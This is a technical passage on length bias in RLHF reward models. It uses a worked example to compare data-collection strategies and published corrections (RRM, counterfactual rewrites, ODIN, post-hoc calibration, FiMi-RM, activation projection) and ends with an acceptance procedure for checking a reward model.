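All of this assumes that some set of weights on the chosen features gives the true reward. In the router example, this holds for length and squared length together, but not for length alone.

With raw length as the only feature, coverage looks perfect because any two answers of different lengths differ in the same single direction. Comparisons of short answers therefore appear to measure the value of length at every length. The weight of +2 fitted to those comparisons has a standard error of about 0.4 after 100 comparisons and 0.04 after 10,000. A pessimistic developer who subtracts two standard errors still scores a 600-token answer above a 200-token one, by 4.8 points with the smaller dataset and 7.7 with the larger. The true difference is −16, so the extra data makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

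Pessimism protects against missing comparisons, but it does not correct a reward model that lacks a squared length term. Comparisons at new lengths can reveal this error, but they cannot fix it until the developer changes the features.

For rewards that are non-linear in their parameters, such as neural networks, the guarantee is weaker. The error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave open whether it can be removed. The error itself may still vanish. They also show that the true parameters minimise the average loss over unlimited data, and Sun and colleagues later proved convergence for neural rewards under smoothness conditions. But neither result guarantees accuracy at lengths missing from the data.

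### Letting the uncertainty choose the pair

The same measure of uncertainty can guide data collection. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pairs whose feature differences are least covered by past comparisons. Das and colleagues turn a similar idea into an algorithm, Active Preference Optimization. At each step, it selects the prompt and pair of answers with the greatest uncertainty, collects a comparison, and refits the reward. They prove that the worst loss on any prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T with T comparisons, whereas the loss from choosing prompts at random may not shrink if prompts far outnumber comparisons. They also report better results than random sampling with small language models, GPT-2 on film reviews and Gemma-2B on conversations. Their main analysis assumes a linear reward, though they extend the method to other families of limited complexity.

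Starting from the short router answers, with candidates of up to 600 tokens, this rule would next select a comparison with a very long answer, such as 600 tokens against 100. The first such comparison is useful because the users' choices will immediately show that the reward cannot keep rising with length. Once the fit predicts that almost everyone will reject the 600-token answer, repeating the comparison adds little. But repeating it also barely changes the uncertainty measure, so the rule may select the same pair again. Choosing by information gain avoids this because a predictable choice provides almost no information.

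### A procedure for collecting the data

Ordinary sampling covers the range of lengths poorly. If the reference model's router answers average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, only 8% of randomly drawn pairs have a midpoint above 200 tokens. So the developer should produce answers across the whole length range for each prompt, including lengths the reference model rarely writes, for example by requesting different word counts.

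For the router question, a first round could use answers of 50, 150, 300 and 600 tokens. People choose 150 over 50 in 88% of comparisons, 300 over 150 in 32%, and 600 over 300 almost never. The peak therefore lies between the midpoints of the first two pairs, 100 and 225 tokens, and interpolating gives 200. More comparisons of 300 and 600 would add little.

The second round should concentrate on pairs whose midpoint is near the estimated peak. People split almost evenly on these pairs, so a small shift in the peak changes the split noticeably, and more so for wide pairs. If the true peak were 220 tokens instead of 200, the share choosing 250 tokens over 150 would rise from 50% to 60%, but the share choosing 350 over 50 would rise from 50% to 77%. If the curvature is already known, the standard error of the estimated peak is 10 tokens after 100 comparisons of the narrow pair and about 3 tokens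 after 100 comparisons of the wide pair.

Wide pairs put the peak in the wrong place if quality falls faster on one side of it than on the other, as it does for users who care about ratios of length. Developers can check for this by also collecting pairs of neighbouring lengths. If the two kinds of pairs give clearly different peaks, the curve is lopsided and the developer should rely on the neighbouring pairs.

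Rankings can provide both kinds of pair at once, because ranking five answers of different lengths implies ten pairwise choices. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives a consistent estimate, but that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples. Fitting the whole ranking assumes that a person picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Zhu and colleagues also cite advice against asking people to rank more than seven items. A developer should still check a few rankings against ordinary pairs, in case seeing so many lengths makes people give length extra weight, as the conjoint studies suggest.

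To separate length from content, some comparisons should pair versions of an answer that give the same facts at different lengths. Others should pair answers of the same length with different content. For example, the developer could pad the 50-token router answer to 200 tokens without mentioning the button and compare it with the complete 200-token answer. A reward fitted to such pairs is less likely to score padding as if it were the missing instruction.

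Finally, the developer has to collect comparisons again after training, because the answers will have changed. Suppose the developer had trained on the reward with its peak at 430 tokens and β = 0.25. The average length would rise from 150 to about 257 tokens, well above anything in the original comparisons. The average quality would be −0.48, almost the same as before training, so the developer would hardly notice a problem from an overall quality score. But if people compared new answers of 200, 250 and 300 tokens, they would choose 250 tokens over 200 only 44% of the time, and 300 over 250 only 32% of the time. Adding these comparisons to the old ones, errors included, brings the estimated peak back to about 200 tokens.

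### RRM: answers from other prompts

Researchers have also altered preference data to change what a reward model learns about length, mostly to make the model ignore it. In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the part of a preference that depends on the prompt from what they call context-free artifacts, which depend only on the answers. Their main examples are length and formatting. They point out that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens.

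For each prompt, they take the two original answers and four answers written for two other prompts. They count each original answer as better than each of the four others, which gives eight new pairs, and count any two of those four as tied, which gives six more. They generate these pairs from about 700,000 comparisons, take a random half, and keep only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. Adding the original comparisons gives 2.4 million training examples.

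The ordinary model and RRM both start from Gemma-2-9b-it. Each reads two answers together and predicts the winner, so neither scores answers separately. RRM was more accurate on RewardBench overall (84.2% versus 80.6%) and much better on difficult chat questions (65.6% versus 51.5%), but worse on reasoning (90.6% versus 94.6%).

They then used the models to label answers for training a language model with DPO, and compared its answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the language model would win if the difference in length had no influence.

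| Reward model | Average answer, in characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| RRM without the ties | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% |

RRM made the answers much shorter than the ordinary reward model did and slightly improved the plain win rate. It improved the length-controlled win rate far more, but that measure is designed to remove the effect of length, so it cannot show whether 1,723 characters is closer to the length people want.

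The model should learn from the ties that length has no value by itself, because an off-topic answer of 50 tokens ties with one of 600. But leaving out the ties made very little difference to the results, so most of the benefit seems to come from pairing relevant answers with irrelevant ones.

RRM keeps the original comparisons, so the model could still learn a prompt-dependent best length from relevant answers, such as 200 tokens for the router question and 500 for another. But the new pairs provide no evidence about where those peaks are, and if every question had the same best length, RRM would treat that preference as an artifact to remove.

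*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) classifies RRM among the methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes. It contrasts these with methods such as CROME, which alter attributes that should matter in order to strengthen their influence on the reward. A developer who believes that answers have a best length would want to apply the second kind of method to length.

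### Counterfactual pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, changed length and content separately. They sampled 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, by adding or removing filler and repetition, paraphrasing, or changing the format. Others kept roughly the same length but changed the content, for instance by removing details or substituting facts. A classifier then filtered out rewrites that failed to keep or change the meaning as intended.

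Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but prefers B once A has been rewritten to B's length. They took this as evidence that A won because of its length, and labeled a pair as biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the preference. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased.

For each biased pair, they trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer an original answer to a version of the same length with worse content. These comparisons produced about 412,000 training pairs, which they used to train one reward model from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model, and to retrain an existing reward model based on the same model. The baselines were the existing reward model and a version of ODIN they rebuilt on OpenLLaMA-3B.

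The table includes accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the much shorter answer. Chatbot Arena is a site where people choose between two models' answers. The last two columns describe language models trained with each reward, which were compared with Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Accuracy when people preferred a much shorter answer | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
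|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 48.6% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| New model | 48.6% | 50.8% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| Existing model, retrained | 50.6% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The language model trained with the retrained reward gave answers 45% shorter than the one trained with the existing reward, and its answers still won more often. This is decent evidence that removing the push towards long answers helps. The evidence that the reward models learned to recognise better content is weak, because none of them scores appreciably above the 50% expected by chance on either the RewardBench pairs or the Chatbot Arena pairs. Retraining only a small set of added weights (LoRA) left accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs at 24.8%.

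Kim and colleagues say they want length to have almost no effect on the reward, so their test for bias is unsuitable for a preference with a peak. Suppose a 200-token router answer has slightly worse content than a 50-token one and would lose by 1 point if their lengths were equal. The 50-token answer loses 2.25 points for its length, so a perfect reward scores the 200-token answer 1.25 points higher. If the 200-token answer is rewritten to 50 tokens, it loses by 1 point. Because the preference flips, the test labels a correct judgement as length bias.

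The training pairs don't show which length is best either. The two answers in each pair have similar lengths, so the data barely cover length, in Zhu and colleagues' sense of coverage. Retraining on these pairs can reduce the existing model's length bias, but it can't teach the model to prefer 200 tokens.

The rewriting method would still help someone looking for a peak. The pairs with equal length and different content teach the model not to reward padding, whether or not length matters. The developer could ask people to compare the rewrites that change only length, instead of putting them through the flip test, and people's choices would show whether wordiness alone has a best amount. But the developer would have to set the rewriting targets in tokens, because Kim and colleagues' five length categories are too coarse. One runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so a 100-token answer and a 200-token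 answer would count as equally long.

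## Checking and correcting a trained reward model

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained, and they can't change the comparisons it was trained on. They can still measure how its scores depend on length, then adjust the scores or train the model further. Most published corrections aim to make length irrelevant, so a developer who believes answers have a best length needs to know how each correction affects a peak in the scores.

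### Reward gained from longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training comes from length. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters against reward models for three datasets, WebGPT (general questions, with human judgements), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with preferences generated by a language model). Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

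They then grouped the answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much training had raised the average reward within each range. These increases accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer answers. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from before and after training fell into the same range. It rose to 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow.

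They also replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length,

r = 1 − |n/L − 1|,

where n is the length in tokens and L is a target between 120 and 250 tokens. Simulated judges, which were themselves language models, compared the results with answers from before training:

| Reward used in training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
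| Length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward that ignores content therefore reproduced nearly all of the improvement. This reward is a tent with its peak at L, so its success does not show that the judges simply liked longer answers. On WebGPT it produced answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty matters because it discourages padding by repetition, so the model has to add description instead. Without the penalty, the WebGPT win rate fell to 53%.

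The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly than their training data did. Always choosing the longer answer would agree with 56% of the WebGPT labels, but the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. The reward models had learned little from most of the comparisons, and their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

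### Newer models penalise verbosity

More recent reward models often have the opposite problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from 2023 based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

For each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a language model wrote 100 solutions. One correct and one incorrect solution were kept, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, at an average of 477 words. A reward model that measures correctness should score the verbose version above the incorrect solution as often as it does the original.

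| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect one | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 84% accuracy when the correct answer is verbose comes almost entirely from a preference for length. The four newer models do worse when the correct answer is verbose. They still choose it more than half the time, but the AllenAI model picks the short wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct answer is also short. Fein and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

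A reward model can reasonably score a 477-word solution below a 171-word one, since a pupil may well prefer the shorter one. The fault is that the penalty for verbosity sometimes outweighs the penalty for being wrong. Some of the drop could also be justified because a rewrite may contain mistakes that the concise solution didn't. The test has correct answers at only two lengths, so it can't show whether a model's score peaks between or beyond them.

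### A perfect reward can correlate with length

Researchers usually summarise length bias as the correlation between reward and length. For a preference with a peak, this number is close to useless. Here it is for the true quality of the router answers, −(l − 2)²:

| Lengths scored (tokens) | Rewards | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 150 | −2.25, −1, −0.25 | +0.99 |
| 100, 200, 300 | −1, 0, −1 | 0 |
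| 250, 300, 350 | −0.25, −1, −2.25 | −0.99 |

The reward is perfect in every row. The zero in the middle row has the same cause as the zero weight a linear reward gets when fitted to these lengths. A reward that ignored length would also produce a zero there.

The perfect reward has a correlation of 0.82 with length on the reference model's own answers, which average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. Singhal and colleagues found no correlation this high in their reward models. A developer who accepted only reward models with a correlation near zero would reject the perfect reward.

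The result also depends on which answers the developer pools. The AllenAI model's scores have a rank correlation of +0.37 with length across all the answers in RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation averages −0.06, and in the GSM8K test the model clearly penalises verbosity. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one, as Fein and colleagues point out, but it can still miss a peak.

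### Subtracting a straight line

The simplest correction is a fixed penalty per token or character:

r′ = r − α × n.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this penalty with α = 0.001 per character, a value from earlier work. The right value depends on the scale of the reward, which varies between models. On RewardBench2, the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers was 0.005 for DeBERTa and 20 for one of the Skywork models. With α = 0.001, that is 1 point per 1,000 characters, the penalty would overwhelm the DeBERTa scores and barely affect the Skywork ones.

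Singhal and colleagues solved the scale problem by multiplying the penalty by the standard deviation of recent rewards. Training with this penalty failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated judges preferred answers from the model trained without the penalty 56% of the time.

A length penalty moves the reward's peak but does not remove it. Subtracting α points per 100 tokens from the perfect router reward gives −(l − 2)² − αl, which peaks at l = 2 − α/2, so each point of penalty makes the best-scoring answer 50 tokens shorter. On the reference model's answers, a penalty of α = 1 brings the correlation between reward and length to zero and puts the peak at 150 tokens, exactly the average length of those answers. Whenever the reward is a parabola and the lengths are spread symmetrically, removing the correlation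 moves the peak to the current average, so training no longer pushes the average length up or down.

The same property is useful when a reward already has a peak in the wrong place. The noisy comparisons of short answers in the previous section produced a peak at about 430 tokens, and a penalty of 1.4 points per 100 tokens would move it to 200. Choosing that penalty requires knowing that 200 is the right length. Such a penalty also can't add a peak to the linear reward of +2 per 100 tokens, because the result is still linear.

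Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the correction into the reward model's training. Their model has two final layers, or heads, on top of the same features, and it predicts people's choices from the sum r_quality + r_length. The loss is

Bradley-Terry loss + λ₁ × length term + λ₂ × overlap term.

The length term pushes the correlation between r_quality and length towards zero and raises the correlation between r_length and length. The overlap term discourages the heads from using the same features. After training, the developer discards r_length.

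To evaluate ODIN, Chen and colleagues trained language models with many settings and plotted a judge's score against average answer length. One reward model beats another only if the language models trained with it score higher at the same length. ODIN beat an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary one had a tuned length penalty, limits on extreme rewards and more tuning. This is good evidence that ODIN leads to better answers at a given length, but it doesn't show which length people want.

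ODIN penalises only a straight-line relation between r_quality and length, so r_quality can still peak at a particular length. By the same algebra as for the fixed penalty, a parabolic peak would end up near the average length of the training answers. In later experiments by the developers of a rival method, ODIN mostly shifted best-of-8 choices from long answers to medium ones rather than short ones. A peak near the average length would produce this shift, but other things might too.

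### Subtracting a curve

Huang and colleagues allow the length effect to have any smooth shape. They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length, and that average true quality is the same at every length. The average reward at each length then estimates the bias, and the corrected reward is

r′ = r − γ × r̂(n),

where r̂(n) is that estimated average and γ is normally 1. To estimate it at a given length, they take the scored answers closest in length (a third of the data in their larger experiments), give more weight to the closest ones, fit a straight line and read off its value. They then repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. This needs no training and no human judgements, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

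Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by 2.9 points on average, or by 3.1 when it followed a fixed penalty. The fixed penalty alone added a little over 2 points. These gains are partly specific to RewardBench, where the better answer is the shorter one 60% of the time. The average gain was largest at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole estimated effect and leaves the models favouring short answers.

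The DPO experiments are more convincing. They used two reward models to choose training pairs for two language models, and the correction raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations. It beat the fixed penalty by 1.4 to 4.2 points.

A weakness of this method is that it pools answers from different prompts. When Fein and colleagues applied it to AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.12.

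For the perfect router reward, the curve of average score against length is the peak itself, so local regression will estimate it accurately and subtract it completely. With γ = 0.5, the peak stays at 200 tokens but at half its height. Huang and colleagues offer γ for cases where true quality depends on length, such as prompts that ask for concise answers. But a smaller γ preserves the bias and the real preference in equal proportion.

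Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a flexible curve during training. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model. A small neural network then receives only the length of each answer and learns to produce a number r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, the reward model continues training on the loss

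Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation of r with r̂|.

Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time. The alternation matters because a reward can be uncorrelated with one curve and still depend on length. For example, rewards of −1, 0 and 1 at 100, 200 and 300 tokens have no correlation with a peaked r̂ of −1, 0 and −1 at the same lengths. The small network can learn the remaining linear trend the next time it is trained.

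The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for longer answers. Zhao and colleagues treat the entire curve as bias. It could equally reflect a real preference for answers of at least 100 tokens, or a mixture of both, because a trained reward model's average scores can't be used to separate bias from preference. The slight fall is weak evidence for a peak, because the curve pools different prompts, and prompts that get long answers may differ in other ways.

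The experiments used one training dataset, Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and two fairly small language models. The results here are for Qwen2.5-7B. A GPT-4 judge determined the win rates by comparing best-of-8 answers with answers from the model before any reward was used.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
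|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 73.8% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 74.5% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 76.4% | 72.6% | 125 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% to 69.8%). The plain win rate rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance with about 800 prompts. Using the rewards to label data for DPO gave a clearer gain. The plain win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, while the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. With Gemma2-9B, the DPO gain was only 1.8 points.

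Zhao and colleagues count a closer match between the two accuracies as a success, but a perfect reward need not have matching accuracies. For router answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, most people prefer the longer answer, so a perfect reward always scores it higher. That makes the reward right whenever someone chose the longer answer and wrong whenever someone chose the shorter one. Matching accuracies are therefore a sensible goal only if length is irrelevant.

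They acknowledge this uncertainty in their limitations, where they say that whether human preferences are entirely independent of length needs more investigation, since people often rate detailed answers more highly and sometimes ask for them. They mean a preference for longer answers, but the same doubt applies to a preference for a best length, and the flexible curve would remove either preference.

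The table shows how much harm these corrections do if the original reward was perfect. As before, training starts from router answers averaging 150 tokens and uses β = 0.1.

| Correction to a perfect reward | Peak afterwards | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 tokens | −0.05 |
| Subtract a line until the correlation is zero | 150 tokens | −0.29 |
| Subtract the whole length curve | none | −0.50 |

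Removing the curve leaves average quality at −0.50, its value before training, so it misses the chance to improve length but does no damage. Either correction would also reduce the biased linear reward to zero, giving a quality of −0.50 instead of −20.5. Removing the effect therefore makes sense when there is good evidence of a severe length bias and no evidence about the best length. It is much less attractive if the reference model's answers are far from the best length. If they averaged 400 tokens, they would stay at that average, with a quality of −4.25.

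### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal features instead of its score. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, h, called activations. They average these lists over the verbose correct answers and over the concise correct answers, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove the part of every h that lies along p:

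h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the last layer is a weighted sum, the verbose and concise answers used to find p now have exactly the same average reward. Nobody has to specify how reward depends on length, and the method can correct either a penalty on verbosity or a preference for it.

On the GSM8K test, the AllenAI model's accuracy with verbose correct answers rose from 56% to 76%, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rose from 71% to 81%, and Skywork-Llama-8B's rose by only two points. DeBERTa's fell from 84% to 47%, a useful result because it reveals that the model had no skill at this task. Accuracy with concise answers barely changed for the newer models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

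They also tried best-of-64 on new GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. For AlpacaEval, they found a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to other AlpacaEval prompts. The length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models and fell for AllenAI's.

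Removing one direction doesn't always remove all information about length. After this removal in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a simple classifier still scored a verbose answer above a concise one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The effect on a peak depends on which answers define the direction. Suppose the two features used earlier place lengths around a circle, with 30 degrees for every 100 tokens, and the reward peaks at 200 tokens. Removing the direction from 100-token to 300-token answers leaves the reward unchanged, because those answers already had equal rewards. Removing the direction from 200-token to 600-token answers makes those two lengths tie, and the reward then peaks halfway between them, at 400 tokens. Real activations are far more complicated, but the method still makes the answers that define the direction tie. A developer should therefore ask people which concise and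 verbose answers they like equally, and use those to define the direction.

### Replacing the length effect

A developer who has comparisons on both sides of the peak can do better than removing the length effect. Keep the trained reward r, and fit people's choices with

r + w₁l + w₂l².

Both weights will be close to zero if r already handles length correctly, and otherwise they correct it. For the router question with the biased reward r = 2l, people's choices imply a total of 4l − l², so the fit gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The corrected reward then peaks at 200 tokens. Fitting these two weights takes far less data than training a new reward model.

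In real data, r also contains information about content and may have the wrong scale, so it should have its own fitted weight. The comparisons need answers that differ in content at each length, or the fit can't separate that weight from w₁. If different questions have different best lengths, w₁ has to depend on the prompt, as in the prompt-sensitive rewards described earlier. The parabola is still unreliable outside the range of lengths people compared.

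### Length-controlled evaluation

Many of these studies judge a correction by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. In the form published in 2024, it comes from a logistic regression in which the log-odds that a model's answer beats the baseline's are

θ + φ × tanh((a − b)/s) + a term for the difficulty of the instruction.

Here a and b are the lengths of the model's answer and the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and tanh is an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1. The regression estimates φ separately for each model. The benchmark then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

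For any value of φ, the length term only rises or only falls as the model's answer gets longer, so it can't represent a peak. Suppose the baseline always writes 200-token router answers and another model writes 100, 200 and 300 tokens equally often. At those lengths the other model wins 27%, 50% and 27% of the time, or 35% on average. Because it wins equally often at 100 and 300 tokens, the fitted φ is zero and the length-controlled win rate is also 35%, although the two models are equally good when their lengths match.

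Chatbot Arena's style control, also from 2024, adjusts a Bradley-Terry ranking based on human votes. Its length term is one weight, shared by all models, multiplied by a rescaled version of

(a − b)/(a + b),

and there are similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. This can't represent a peak either. The expression is ⅓ for a 100-token answer against a 50-token one and also for a 600-token answer against a 300-token one. Router users choose the longer answer 78% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second, but the length term has to push both predictions in the same direction. Either benchmark may revise its formula, so it is worth checking the current code.

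Length control is still useful for its original purpose of stopping models from winning by being wordy. Huang and colleagues measured how much AlpacaEval win rates vary when the same models are told to be concise or verbose. Length control reduced this variation from 28% to 11%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's February 2024 ranking from 0.93 to 0.98.

But a developer who wants to know whether people prefer the new lengths should use plain win rates from human judges.

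### An acceptance procedure

The following checks apply to a new, downloaded or newly corrected reward model. They need human comparisons that were not used to train or correct it.

1. Establish what people want by plotting their choices against the pair midpoint for each main type of question. The plot shows whether the reward should be flat in length or have a peak, and roughly where.

2. Score answers at several lengths for each prompt, from well below the shortest useful answer to well above the longest one the language model might write after training. Include sets that keep the facts the same and sets of natural answers. Plot reward against length separately for each prompt, and don't rely on a correlation.

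3. Compare the predicted and observed shares choosing the longer answer in each midpoint group. With 200 comparisons in a group, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. Then add length and squared length to the reward and refit. Weights clearly different from zero mean that the reward handles length wrongly, even if its overall accuracy is good.

4. Test length against correctness. Pair concise and verbose correct answers with wrong answers of various lengths. A moderate penalty for an unsuitable length is fine, but it shouldn't regularly make a wrong answer win.

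5. Run best-of-N with increasing N and record the length of the chosen answers. With the linear router reward, the average keeps rising with N, while with the true reward the chosen lengths settle around 200 tokens. Have people compare the answers chosen at small and large N.

6. If the reward fails, correct it according to what people wanted in the first check. Remove the length effect if they were indifferent, and replace it if they had a best length. Then repeat the checks on the corrected reward, and again on answers from the language model trained with it.
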